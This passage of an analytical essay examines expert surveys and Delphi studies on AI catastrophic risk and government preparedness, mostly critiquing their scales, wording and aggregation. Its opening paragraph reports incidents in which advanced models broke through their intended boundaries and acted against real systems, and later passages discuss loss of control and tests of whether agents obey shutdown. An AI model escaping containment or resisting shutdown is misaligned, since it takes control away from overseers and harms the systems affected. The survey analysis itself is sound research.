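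In July and August 2026, after the survey, several developers and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed incidents in which advanced models had broken through their intended boundaries and acted against real systems. Tkeshelashvili said in the press release that the incidents would have influenced the results. They might have made respondents more pessimistic about keeping agents contained. Their effect on answers about regaining control is harder to guess, because an incident that engineers stop quickly is evidence that containment can fail but also that control can be regained. Before the incidents, the median estimate among all respondents was already a 33 percent chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years.

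### Nuclear systems

The nuclear section also had 42 respondents, mostly specialists in defence or in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They gave the survey's only direct rating of government preparedness. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report in the heading of an appendix chart that "almost no one thinks the government is prepared to manage AI in nuclear systems".

This is closer to the Australian adequacy question than anything else in their results, but it covers only AI in the nuclear forces. That includes nuclear command, control and communications, the network that detects an attack, informs leaders and carries their orders. A respondent could think the government is unprepared for AI in the nuclear forces but well prepared for AI-assisted cyberattacks.

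US policy already keeps nuclear launch decisions in human hands. Across the whole survey, 96 percent of respondents said that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 89 percent said that AI should not control the command network autonomously. In July 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved language that would bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

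But the nuclear respondents mainly feared that AI would mislead the person making the decision, which requiring a human decision would not prevent. Sixty-two percent ranked erroneous or ambiguous AI recommendations among the top three risks, and the same share included automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output, under time pressure. If an AI system combining satellite and radar data wrongly reported incoming missiles, a president with a few minutes to decide would still make the decision, as the policy requires, but based on a false warning that nobody had time to check. Several respondents said that operators have no reliable way to confirm an AI-generated input before such a decision.

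Preparedness here would mean testing the systems that feed information to decision-makers and keeping a source of warning that doesn't depend on the same software. The government could also leave AI out of some functions. Half the nuclear respondents were concerned about integrating AI into the command network, while 21 percent viewed it positively. Respondents trusted AI most in protective functions and least in command authority. On arms control, 72 percent supported confidence-building measures, such as countries telling one another how they use AI in these networks, and 26 percent supported relying on informal norms alone.

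### Biological and chemical weapons

Only 25 people answered the section on chemical and biological weapons. About 13 of them thought AI favours attackers, and three thought it favours defenders. On timing, 33 percent said AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, and another 37 percent expected it to do so within two to three years.

At the launch event, Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called this level of agreement surprising, according to Mauro. She said people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience usually agree less. Respondents were similarly divided in their written answers. They generally accepted that AI can design pathogens, but many said that growing, storing and spreading them remains the hard part.

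This disagreement affects where a government should look for gaps. Testing AI models matters most if design is an attacker's main obstacle, but officials need to watch laboratories and suppliers more closely if it is production. When asked for the single most useful defensive application of AI, 36 percent of respondents chose pathogen surveillance and early warning, which would help in either case. About five people (20 percent) chose screening orders for synthetic DNA, and the same number chose speeding up medical treatments.

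### Which safeguards respondents trust

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also asked all respondents to rate ways of reducing catastrophic AI risk from 1 (not effective) to 5 (highly effective). Testing and evaluating models ranked first and international coordination last, but they report two sets of percentages. In the summary of their policy chapter, the figures are 79 percent for testing, 74 percent for technical safeguards, 71 percent for operational governance (how organisations manage the systems they run) and 44 percent for international coordination. In the detailed finding, 74 percent rated testing 4 or 5, and 69 percent did so for technical safeguards.

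They don't explain the difference, but the higher figures probably leave out people who answered "unsure". If 6 percent were unsure about testing, 74 out of the other 94 would be 79 percent. If 7 percent were unsure about technical safeguards, 69 percent would become 74 percent. The lower figures are safer to quote because they appear to count everyone who answered the question. Counting the "unsure" answers would lower the operational governance figure the most, from 71 percent to about 62, because 12 percent were unsure about it.

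Testing comes first in both sets, which strengthens the complaint that the government can't do enough testing independently. Large majorities also gave high ratings to emergency preparedness and to monitoring and reporting, so respondents thought a government could do more than try to prevent a crisis.

The low rating for international coordination is harder to interpret, because 61 percent of respondents in the same survey wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and the lack of international norms for military AI was the top diplomatic concern. Respondents may have thought coordination would work well if countries managed it but doubted that they would, and a rating of "effectiveness" could reflect either judgement. They could also reasonably have expected more from arms control, which is a narrower goal than coordination against catastrophic AI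 risk in general.

### Respondents who disagreed

Respondents disagreed about whether the government takes AI risk too lightly. One said that "leadership has focused too much on the risk" and that this holds back innovation. Some put winning the competition with other countries first, while others wanted to move resources into arms control even if the United States lost some capability. The question about gaps could not measure the size of these two groups, because both could name law as a gap, one wanting fewer rules and the other more.

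Several respondents also objected to basing policy on artificial general intelligence (AI with human-level ability in every field) or superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability). They argued that AI companies have a commercial interest in defining these terms to attract investment, and that the government can improve its use of AI without deciding whether either will arrive. This was a minority view in a survey whose median respondent expected artificial general intelligence by 2032.

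The objection is strongest against plans that depend on the label. A rule that took effect when a company achieved "general intelligence" would lead to years of argument over whether it had. It would be much easier to apply a rule that took effect when a model could break into a well-defended network without help, and a sceptic about general intelligence could support it. The objection is weaker as a reason to put off preparing, because officials still need some view of how capable AI might become to decide how much to spend and how soon. Not all the sceptics were relaxed about AI, and one thought that people were "vastly overestimating the gains" from current systems and vastly underestimating the risks.

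In the report's foreword, Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, and Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive, argue that more testing capacity inside and outside government could resolve the disagreement over loss of control. Better tests could show whether current agents obey a shutdown order or whether a military system fails when its data are poor. They would help less in settling what AI will be able to do several years from now, which is what much of the disagreement is about.

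## Confidence that governments will keep pace

Ratings of a government's current defences against AI risk don't show whether it is improving them quickly or letting them go out of date. Forecasts can give some indication. In the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) survey, Brandt and Segal found that only 5 percent of foreign policy experts expected domestic institutions to keep pace with AI by 2035. European experts were about as pessimistic. In 2024, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues asked 22 of them about the next ten years for *Governing rapid technological change* (2025). Eighteen thought it likely that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up, and none thought it unlikely.

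### What a forecast of failure means

Experts who call today's measures inadequate may still expect next year's bill to fix them. It is more worrying if they think institutions will be lagging in 2035, because that forecast, at least in theory, already accounts for nine years of new laws, agencies and budgets. Such a forecast is a reason to prefer measures that keep working without frequent updates, such as a standing power to order a dangerous model off the market, over a list of banned capabilities that parliament has to revise every year.

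"Keeping pace" compares the speed of government with the speed of AI progress, and the answer doesn't show which one the expert had in mind. An expert who chose "badly lagging" may expect slow regulators, or may expect excellent regulators and AI progress that no institution could follow. CFR also told respondents at the start of the questionnaire that by 2035 "the frontier will have advanced considerably", which may have encouraged them to picture fast progress.

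The respondents were probably better placed to predict what governments will do than how fast AI will advance. Among those who described their background, 73 percent rated their familiarity with international relations at 4 or 5 out of 5, but only 39 percent did so for technical developments in AI.

Five percent of the 237 people who completed the survey is about 12 people. Some of the other 95 percent may have chosen the neutral option rather than predicting failure. CFR's summary of the results puts the figure under a heading about experts agreeing that governance "is failing", but the survey had no question about how well governments are doing now.

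CFR next asked where institutions' lag behind AI was most likely to cause social or political instability. The options were democratic backsliding, courts unable to handle AI-related harms, regulators captured by AI companies, and disruption to the labour market. None involved cyberattacks or biological weapons. According to Brandt and Segal, the top concerns were job losses, democratic backsliding and regulatory capture, so some respondents may have been thinking more about unemployment benefits than about emergency plans.

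One of the European experts rejected the idea of a race between law and technology. The expert called the claim that regulation must lag behind innovation "an old argument and not universally true", reasoning that laws set out values that new technologies have to respect. This argument has some merit, since a law against poisoning a town's water doesn't need an amendment each time a company releases a new AI model.

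Enforcing an AI law is harder than writing one, since someone has to work out what the model did and who was responsible. Ojanen and colleagues asked experts what would keep the European Union's AI rules up to date, and 12 of 18 rated sufficient resources for enforcement "very important". Only six gave that rating to a technology-neutral definition of AI, which lawmakers use to keep a law from becoming outdated. If these experts are right, a government with a good law could still fall behind because it didn't hire the people to enforce it.

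### International rules and the effect of an accident

CFR's respondents were also pessimistic about international rules. They placed the world of 2035 on a scale from each major country running its own competing framework to all of them following common, enforced rules (100). More than 80 percent answered below the midpoint, and the median answer was 29.

This forecast is about coordination between countries, so it is weak evidence of how well any one country is prepared. The United States, China and the EU could each have strict, well-funded regulators and still fall at the fragmented end of the scale. Fragmentation matters most for threats that cross borders easily. A developer could release an open-weight model from the country with the loosest rules, and strict regulators elsewhere could not recall it.

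The questionnaire listed seven events and asked respondents how far each would shift their estimates if it happened within three years. Over 70 percent thought a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent, and only 9 percent expected it to have minimal effect. CFR's summary states that over 70 percent consider such an accident "the most likely trigger for change", but respondents were not asked how likely an accident was, or whether it was likelier than the other six events to come first. More than 70 percent also expected more coherence from a binding international treaty, which would make governance more coherent almost by definition.

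Most of these experts expected governments to respond to an accident. Fewer, 44 percent, expected protests against AI to make governance more coherent, while 35 percent expected protests to have little effect. More than half thought a conflict between the United States and China would fragment governance further.

If these experts are right about accidents, a small one could leave the world better prepared for a large one. But rules made after the first serious accident would come too late if nobody could reverse it, as with the theft and spread of a very dangerous model.

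### Policies that experts want but do not expect

Ojanen and colleagues ran a Policy Delphi, a version of the Delphi method that aims to bring out disagreement rather than produce consensus. They invited 203 policymakers, academics, think tank staff and people from industry. Twenty-nine took part, 12 of them in both rounds. Unlike in an ordinary Delphi study, participants did not revise their first answers.

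The experts rated how probable and how desirable they found several statements about the future. The gap between the two ratings was largest for international governance. Eighty-six percent thought robust global instruments for governing AI by the end of the decade were desirable, but only six of 22 thought they were likely. Ojanen and colleagues conclude that the policies the experts found most desirable were among those they thought least probable and feasible.

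The conclusion is most convincing for policies that need rival governments to agree, and less so for citizen participation, the other main example. The experts called new ways of involving citizens highly desirable, but they put participation last when ranking priorities for AI governance, which, unlike calling something desirable, required trade-offs.

Not every policy the experts thought unlikely was popular with them. Ten of the 22 experts thought it unlikely that governments would severely restrict larger and more capable models on safety grounds within the next few years. Only 48 percent wanted governments to do so, and 24 percent thought it undesirable. The low expectations for this policy partly reflect disagreement about whether governments should adopt it.

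The experts rated how important enforcement resources were, but not how likely the EU was to provide them, so it is unclear whether they were pessimistic about the measure they thought mattered most. The EU could take that measure without persuading the US or China. There is now some reason for pessimism, because the European Commission proposed loosening parts of its digital rules in 2025, and Ojanen and colleagues suggest that the law's claim to be future-proof is already weakening.

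### AXA's yearly question

Every year, the French insurer AXA surveys people it calls risk experts and members of the public, so its figures come closest to a record of confidence over time. In 2023, 7 percent of almost 3,500 experts said public authorities were ready for AI, and 16 percent said companies were, according to the insurance magazine Carrier Management. For public authorities, AXA's *Future Risks Report* (2025) gives 11 percent, and Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2026* (2026) gives 9 percent.

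The rise from 7 to 11 percent may not be real. The figures in the 2025 and 2026 editions cover only experts who had put AI among their top five risks, while Carrier Management describes the 2023 figure as a share of all the experts. If AXA did narrow the group, the two percentages describe different groups, and the later one covers the people who worry most about AI.

That group also changed as AI became a more common worry. AXA (2023) reported that AI and big data, which it treats as a single risk, rose from 14th place among experts in 2022 to fourth in 2023. The risk reached first place in 2026, but AXA also cut its list from 25 risks to 20 that year, so respondents had fewer alternatives.

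A change in the mix of countries could also move the figure. Only 3 percent of the European experts who chose AI in 2026 thought authorities were well prepared. In 2025, about 48 percent of AXA's experts were in Europe. If the same share of those who answered about AI in 2026 were European, the figure for the rest of the world would be about 15 percent. If the European share then fell to 38 percent, the global result would rise from 9 to 10 percent without anyone changing their mind. A two-point fall between 2025 and 2026 is therefore weak evidence of a fall in confidence.

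The European figure is striking because the EU adopted a broad AI law, the AI Act, in 2024. AXA counts Britain and Türkiye as part of Europe, though the law does not apply there, and the European experts were also gloomier than average about social tensions in 2025. Even with the new law, many of them evidently did not think their governments were well prepared.

In the wording it printed for terrorism in 2025, AXA asked whether public authorities were "well prepared for the emergence of" the risk, and its chart counts the people who answered yes. Someone who thinks a government is fairly well prepared could reasonably answer no. The question doesn't name a law, an agency or a particular government, so it measures general confidence more than the adequacy of any specific policy.

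In 2025, 82 percent of the survey's "experts" worked for AXA, which included all staff who answered, whether or not they had expertise in a specific risk. They may know a lot about risk in general, but few are likely to have studied how governments regulate AI.

### AI compared with other risks

AXA's survey, unlike the Australian one, also covers risks unrelated to AI. The table shows the share of respondents who said in 2025 that public authorities were well prepared.

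| Risk | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI and big data | 11% | 33% |
| Climate change | 12% | 32% |
| Social tensions and movements | 12% | 33% |
| Geopolitical instability | 16% | 33% |
| New security threats and terrorism | 19% | About 40% |

AI and demographic change tied for the lowest expert score of the 25 risks. But the experts had little confidence in governments on any of the risks in the table, and AI scored only eight points below terrorism, which governments have spent decades and a great deal of money preparing for. The experts were similarly doubtful about cybersecurity, with 80 percent saying authorities were not well prepared. Most of their pessimism about AI therefore seems to reflect doubts about governments in general, and only a small part seems specific to AI.

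Governments have had ministries, targets and treaties for climate change for many years, yet AXA (2022) found that only 14 percent of experts thought authorities were well prepared for it. AXA's *Future Risks Report* (2026) put the figure at 12 percent in 2025 and 13 percent in 2026. A score of around 10 percent for AI therefore doesn't imply that governments have done nothing. The experts may think the measures are small compared with the problem.

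AI fell further behind climate change between 2025 and 2026, from one point lower to four points lower. A plausible reason is speed, since governments have more time to respond to an ageing population than to a technology that changes every few months. Respondents to AXA's *Future Risks Report* (2024) thought AI and big data were emerging faster than any other risk, and in 2026, 54 percent of the experts who chose AI called it "rapidly emerging".

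A different group of people rated each risk, which weakens these comparisons. Someone who thinks the government has terrorism under control is less likely to put terrorism among their top five worries, and so less likely to answer the question about it. This probably lowers the scores for every risk, though not necessarily by the same amount.

### Experts and the public

Both the public and experts seem to doubt that governments are prepared for AI, though the experts are more doubtful. In 2025, 33 percent of the public said authorities were well prepared for AI, compared with 11 percent of AXA's experts. Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2025* (2025) found only three of the 25 risks for which a majority of the public considered authorities prepared. Brandt and Segal cite a March 2026 poll in which 74 percent of Americans thought their government was not doing enough to regulate AI.

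The two groups differ in more than expertise. AXA surveyed the public in 18 countries and experts in 57, and a fifth of the public sample was American. The experts mostly work in insurance, an industry with a commercial interest in the subject. *In the face of global fragmentation, insurers are pillars of resilience*, AXA's press release about the 2025 results, promotes insurers as a key source of solutions and contrasts confidence in their role with lower confidence in that of national authorities. Experts who work in insurance may sincerely believe this, but they are not neutral.

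General distrust of government doesn't fully explain the gap either. When AXA asked about future crises as a whole, 19 percent of experts and 16 percent of the public had full confidence in public authorities' ability to manage them. But the experts were much more doubtful than the public when they rated authorities on the particular risks that worried them most.

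## How experts are questioned: scales, scenarios and repeated rounds

AXA's respondents answered a short question once, without seeing anyone else's reasons. Researchers can learn more from a panel by defining the question precisely, letting experts read one another's reasoning and then asking again. The whole procedure, called elicitation, can change the result considerably even when the experts and their knowledge stay the same.

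### From a question to an estimate

Suppose a government wants to know how likely criminals are to poison a town's water with help from AI. Researchers have to define the event before they question experts. They have to decide whether to count every attempt or only those that make people ill, and whether using a chatbot just to translate an email counts as help from AI. They also need to specify a place and a period, such as Australia before the end of 2030. Otherwise an expert thinking about next year and another thinking about the next fifty years could appear to disagree when they don't.

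Next they choose a scale. Experts can pick a word such as "likely", tick a range, give a percentage, or spread 100 points over several outcomes. Spreading points takes the most effort, but it lets experts record that they expect little harm and also fear a disaster.

The experts first answer privately, so that nobody simply follows the most senior person in the group. The researchers then circulate the answers and reasons. One expert may point out that most of the utilities can run their pumps by hand, and another may realise that they had been counting failed attempts. Everyone can then revise their answers. Revision can spread a popular mistake through the panel as easily as a useful fact.

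### One round or several

A one-shot survey ends once the experts have answered privately. AXA, CFR, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues all used this format, which is cheap and lets busy people take part. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) calls it the weak version of expert questioning because it records opinions "without letting them meet each other".

A Delphi study adds further anonymous rounds of questions. According to *Probability of Inconsistencies in Theory Revision* (2014), the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed the method for the US Air Force, and the first published study used it to estimate how many bombs would cause a given amount of damage.

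*Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) describes a stricter version for estimating numbers. The organisers train the experts and give them all the same file of evidence. Each expert then states the lowest and highest plausible values and three points in between, such as the value that the true figure has an even chance of exceeding. They also give their reasons. The organisers stop when nobody changes their answers, or after a fixed number of rounds, usually two or three. A fixed limit may end the process while experts are still changing their minds.

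Two other protocols make more use of conversation. In IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), experts estimate privately, discuss their differences and estimate privately again. The organisers combine the second estimates by a formula, so the experts don't have to agree. In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, a facilitator asks a small group for private judgements and then leads a discussion. The group then settles on one set of probabilities that an impartial observer might hold after hearing the discussion. Both protocols take a lot of time per question, so they suit a few important quantities better than a long list of risks.

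It is harder to show that repeated rounds make experts' answers more accurate than to show that they bring the experts closer together. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting research, cites work by Rowe and Wright in which Delphi groups forecast more accurately than unstructured groups. This is a good reason to prefer private answers and controlled feedback to an open meeting, where the loudest person may sway the group. But it doesn't show that a panel's third-round average is more accurate than its first-round average, which is what would justify the extra rounds. Those rounds also cost money, and some experts drop out along the way.

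Agreement is much easier to produce than accuracy, since experts tend to move towards the group once they have seen its answers. If five experts put the chance of an attack at 5, 10, 20, 30 and 60 percent, the average is 25 percent. If each then moves halfway towards that average, their answers run from 15 to 42.5 percent. The spread has halved, but the average is still 25, so the combined forecast is no more accurate. It improves only if the people who know less move further than the people who know more, which is why the experts' written reasons matter more than their numbers.

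Convergence can also remove useful information. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) argues that consensus methods in general move answers towards averages and lose the conditions that experts attach to them. An expert might think that the chance of an attack is 60 percent if utilities let AI agents control their pumps and 5 percent if they don't. If that expert settles on 25 percent to agree with the group, the government doesn't learn how much the risk depends on who controls the pumps, which it could have acted on.

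Even a genuine consensus is only evidence of what experts believe. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* warns that studies often report agreement about a defence as if it showed that the defence works. If a panel agreed unanimously that emergency drills protect water supplies, someone would still have to check whether water supplies are better protected in towns that hold drills.

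### The Delphi study of 24 AI risks

Saeri and colleagues, who work mainly at the research group MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, ran the three rounds of their study in September, October and November 2025. The number of experts with the knowledge to rate a given risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency in AI systems.

According to MIT FutureTech, the question for each risk began "Assuming Business as Usual, how likely is each of the following levels of harm". Experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm for the five years from 2025 to 2030, then did the same for the "Pragmatic Mitigations" scenario. The scale covered ten areas of harm, three of which appear here.

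| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss (US$) | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | No or minor violations |
| Minor | Worse injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Mass casualties, up to a million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
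| Catastrophic | Over a million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

This format requires each expert to put a number on every level, so it would show disagreements about the chance of a disaster. In the Australian survey, two people could disagree about that chance and still give identical answers.

Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm. With pragmatic mitigations, five stayed above 10 percent and all 24 were at 5 percent or higher. The five were dangerous capabilities (12 percent), weapons and cyberattacks (12 percent), environmental harm (12 percent), power centralisation (11 percent), and inequality and unemployment (11 percent). The table gives the averages for the five risks with the highest expected severity.

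| Risk | Catastrophic, business as usual | 95% interval | Catastrophic, with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

The counts of 18 and five are rough. Saeri and colleagues use 10 percent only as a reference line and acknowledge that small changes to the scale could push a risk across it. The five risks that stayed above the line did so by one or two points, and the intervals in the table are 9 to 13 points wide, so a different panel could easily have left three or eight risks above it.

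The ranking is based on expected severity, which is the average of the severity levels, numbered from 1 to 5, weighted by the probability an expert gives each one. In an example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, probabilities of 20 percent for negligible harm, 30 percent for minor, 30 percent for substantial, 15 percent for severe and 5 percent for catastrophic give a score of 2.55. Every step between levels counts equally, so an expert's answer scores 3 whether they are certain of substantial harm or see even odds of negligible and catastrophic harm. The top five risks were practically tied, with scores between 3.44 and 3.49.

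An outcome can also count as "catastrophic" without mass death, because reaching that level in any one of the ten areas is enough. A loss of $100 billion ranks the same as a million deaths, or $100,000 per death, whereas the Australian scale equated 1,000 deaths with A$20 billion, or A$20 million per death. Financial losses therefore qualify as catastrophic much more easily in the Delphi study, and some of the 21 percent for weapons and cyberattacks probably reflects very expensive cybercrime. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that the experts saw one chance in five of AI acquiring dangerous abilities with weapons or doing harm that "could kill millions". A reader would reasonably take that as a forecast about deaths, but the experts weren't asked to forecast deaths separately.

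Saeri and colleagues give no figure in their text for how far the answers moved between rounds, but they publish some of the experts' comments. One expert raised the education sector from "minimally" to "highly" vulnerable after reading the others' comments. Another raised their severity scores for competitive dynamics because they now traced some disasters back to companies cutting corners on safety. Several wrote that they had read the objections and stood by their ratings. The researchers chose these excerpts for their clarity and variety, so the excerpts don't show how common each reaction was.

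Even a measure of how much answers changed between rounds would be hard to interpret. The researchers pre-filled each expert's earlier answers to save effort, so an unchanged answer could mean that the expert was firmly convinced or had simply skipped past the question. Only 214 of the 272 experts completed all three rounds, and an average can shift when people drop out, even if nobody changes their mind. The experts may also have had only one chance to revise their harm estimates after seeing other people's, since the supplement's example of severity feedback comes only from the third round.

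The panel did not reach a consensus on the chance of catastrophe. For ratings of vulnerability and responsibility, Saeri and colleagues defined consensus as at least 90 percent of answers falling within one point of the median and a majority falling exactly on it. They set no such test for the harm estimates, which they report as averages, and they say experts "diverge sharply" on the catastrophic end of the scale. The 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities is an average of estimates from experts who still disagreed after three rounds.

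### The gap between the two scenarios

The difference between the scenarios indirectly measures what current policy leaves undone. For dangerous capabilities, the panel's estimate of the chance of catastrophe fell from 21.5 percent under business as usual to 12 percent with pragmatic measures. The panel evidently thought that measures nobody would take under business as usual could remove nearly half of the danger. If governments and companies were already taking every pragmatic measure, the two estimates would be the same, however large the remaining risk.

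The gap between the two probabilities is therefore closer to an adequacy rating than either probability alone. A risk of 12 percent in both scenarios would suggest that governments had already taken the sensible options, while a fall from 12 to 2 percent would suggest neglect. But the study covers the whole world, and companies as well as governments, so the gap can't be used to rate any particular government.

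The ranking of the gaps depends on how one measures them. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics both fell by about ten percentage points, more than the other risks, but competitive dynamics fell further in proportion, by more than half. This is slightly surprising, because a race between companies and between countries sounds hard to fix cheaply. One expert thought developers could do a lot by forming a mutual insurance company and policing each other through it, but was less sure about the international level. Saeri and colleagues point out that a high risk has more room to fall, so a large drop may partly reflect a high starting point.

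The gap also depends on how experts interpreted the scenarios. Business as usual meant continuing "existing practices", which leaves it unclear whether to count a law that parliament has passed but regulators don't yet enforce. An expert who didn't know about a new testing programme might have counted it as an additional mitigation, overstating what governments had left undone.

The phrase "pragmatic and cost-effective" was even more open to interpretation. Saeri and colleagues tested the survey on six people beforehand and found that they pictured realistic measures for the near term. The published comments show how widely such measures could vary. For dangerous capabilities, one expert listed limits on computing power and compulsory testing before release. For misalignment (AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's), another expected much of the benefit to come from slowing AI progress,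 which many governments would not consider pragmatic. A third objected to the word "cost-effective", arguing that nuclear safety doesn't work by saving money. If experts had all rated the same package, such as compulsory testing plus a power to withdraw models, the gap would be easier to interpret, though it would apply only to that package.

A law that takes three years to pass could affect only the last two years of the forecast. Some experts may also have given a small reduction because they expected the measures to arrive late, even if they thought the measures would work well.

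The format may also have caused some of the drop, because the same experts answered for both scenarios and few people would say that an effort to reduce a risk achieves nothing. Average severity fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points for all 24 risks, a narrow range for problems as different as toxic content and bioweapons. One expert noticed a shift of about five points in the answers on overreliance and wondered how much of it came from a habit of subtracting round numbers. Giving each scenario to a different half of the panel would have tested this, but the groups would have been much smaller.

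Experts also had to guess how fast AI would improve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a survey from May and June 2026, instead asks forecasters about harm under specified scenarios for AI progress. Combining the two methods would show whether experts who see little benefit from mitigations doubt the policies themselves or expect AI to improve too fast for them to work.

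### Adding up 18 risks

The combined chance of catastrophe from the 18 risks at or above 10 percent depends on how much they overlap. If each had exactly a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 and all were independent, the chance of avoiding every one would be 0.9 to the 18th power, or about 15 percent, which leaves about an 85 percent chance of at least one catastrophe. If the risks overlapped completely, so that all 18 catastrophes happened or none did, the chance would be 10 percent.

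Most plausible answers lie in between. If the 18 risks fell into three independent groups, with complete overlap inside each group, the total would be 27 percent. With six groups it would be 47 percent. The individual answers are consistent with all of these totals, so an expert could give sensible figures for every risk without forming a view on whether a catastrophe is likely.

Neither complete independence nor complete overlap between the risks is plausible, since a reckless race between AI companies would affect the chance of a dangerous model, and environmental collapse could come without mass unemployment. Some overlap has to exist, because 18 chances of 10 percent add up to 180 percent, so the risks can't be mutually exclusive. The expected number of risks that reach the catastrophic level is 1.8 whatever the overlap, but greater overlap concentrates those catastrophes in fewer possible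 futures.

Saeri and colleagues did not ask experts for the total probability of an AI catastrophe, and they warn against inferring a high one. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) likewise says that the figures for individual risks should not be combined. In the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), however, Michael Noetel, one of the researchers, gives a single figure, saying that the experts saw at least a 10 percent probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI. That is true, but the minimum should be higher. The total can't be below the 21.5 percent given for catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone, at least among the experts who rated that risk.

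Part of the overlap comes from the list itself. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Other items mainly contribute to harms listed separately, and experts disagreed about how to count them. One expert gave governance failure a 40 percent chance of catastrophic harm because it leads to racing and unsafe deployment. Another gave lack of transparency a low chance of harm because other risks on the list "better captured" its consequences. Both approaches are reasonable, but an average of estimates made in these two ways has no clear meaning.

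Asking about each risk separately is still a good way to set priorities, which was the study's aim. But a government that wants to know the overall danger it faces also needs experts to estimate the chance of any AI catastrophe in the period. The researchers could then show each expert this total beside their separate answers. An expert who had given 20 percent for weapons and 12 percent for everything combined would have to change one of the two figures.

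### How wording and scales shape answers

The same experts can give different answers when the format changes. In the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 17 of the 111 respondents gave percentile forecasts that were out of order. This is like saying that an event has a 25 percent chance of happening by 2035 but a 50 percent chance by 2032, which is impossible. The respondents had long careers in national security, so the most likely explanation is that percentiles confused them or that they hurried. A form that flagged impossible answers would have caught the mistake.

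Spreading 100 points avoids that error but may introduce another. An expert with no idea what to expect might give each of the five levels 20 points, which puts a 20 percent chance on catastrophe. If a quarter of a panel did this and everyone else put the chance at 7 percent, the average would be just over 10 percent, enough to add the risk to the list of 18. The top risks had an expected severity of nearly 3.5, and an even spread would give 3, so the actual panel was not simply spreading its points evenly. But even a slight tendency to do so would raise the figures for catastrophes that most people consider unlikely. The effect would be larger on a scale with three levels of catastrophe and two of lesser harm.

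A "don't know" option lets people avoid guessing. Saeri and colleagues offered one for vulnerability and responsibility, but they don't mention one for the harm estimates, and several experts wrote that their severity ratings for the welfare of AI systems reflected uncertainty about the question. The severity scale described only harm to people, institutions and the environment, so experts had to adapt it. The researchers left these results out of their main charts and warned against reading the low scores as a judgement that the issue doesn't matter.

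Bands can also have gaps between them, so some answers fit no band. One expert asked which level to choose for a loss between $10 billion and $100 billion, because the severe level ended at $10 billion and the catastrophic level began at $100 billion. The researchers had created the gap on purpose when they raised the catastrophic threshold from the $10 billion used in the trial run, because some risks were already causing more damage than that every year. The verbal labels in the Australian results have a smaller gap, since "realistic probability" ends at 50 percent and "likely" begins at 55. Labels without numerical ranges are a bigger problem, because one expert may use "likely" to mean 60 percent and another to mean 90 percent.

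The new threshold could also be read in more than one way. At least one expert commented that AI-assisted scams already exceed the catastrophic level of "$20b per year". That figure is not on the scale, but $100 billion divided by five years is $20 billion, so the expert seems to have added up small crimes over the whole period. Others may have pictured a single $100 billion disaster. A few experts counting the first way could raise the average substantially. If one expert in ten put the chance of catastrophe at 100 percent on these grounds and the other nine said 12 percent, the average would be about 21 percent.

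Experts also had no rule for weighing AI's benefits against its harms. One noted that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year lost their jobs for a year, the losses would count as catastrophic even if society as a whole was flourishing. Another asked whether to measure harm in absolute terms or against what would have happened without AI. Vasco Grilo, commenting on Slattery's *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a post announcing the study, wondered how much the probabilities would change if the question covered all sources of risk. If they would barely change, AI may be present in most future disasters without making them more likely. Governments would need to know whether this is the case, because rules for AI would do little about disasters that would have happened without it.

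Verbal scales caused similar confusion about governments. The panel generally rated "governance actors", meaning those who write or enforce rules and standards, as highly or primarily responsible for addressing the risks. One expert insisted on "minimally responsible", reasoning that a judge isn't responsible for crimes, but might well have agreed with the others about what regulators should do. The rating also combined obligation, capability and causal influence, so a high score doesn't mean experts think governments can act.

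The order of the options is easier to deal with. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues could have shuffled their list of gaps for each respondent, so that no item always appeared near the top. Shuffling doesn't work for a scale that runs from "negligible" to "catastrophic", but researchers can reverse it for half the panel and compare the results.

Changing the task can also change how the risks rank. When Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to name their top three concerns from the full list, overreliance on AI ranked eighth, compared with twentieth by expected severity. Part of the difference comes from who answered, because only people with relevant expertise had estimated its severity. The rest may come from the task, since people can choose three concerns without estimating the deaths or financial losses each would cause.

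## Who counts as an expert and who answers

Even a well-worded survey question produces unreliable ratings if respondents don't know the subject or if the people who know it best don't respond. Surveys of government preparedness for AI risk have both problems to some extent.

### Three kinds of knowledge

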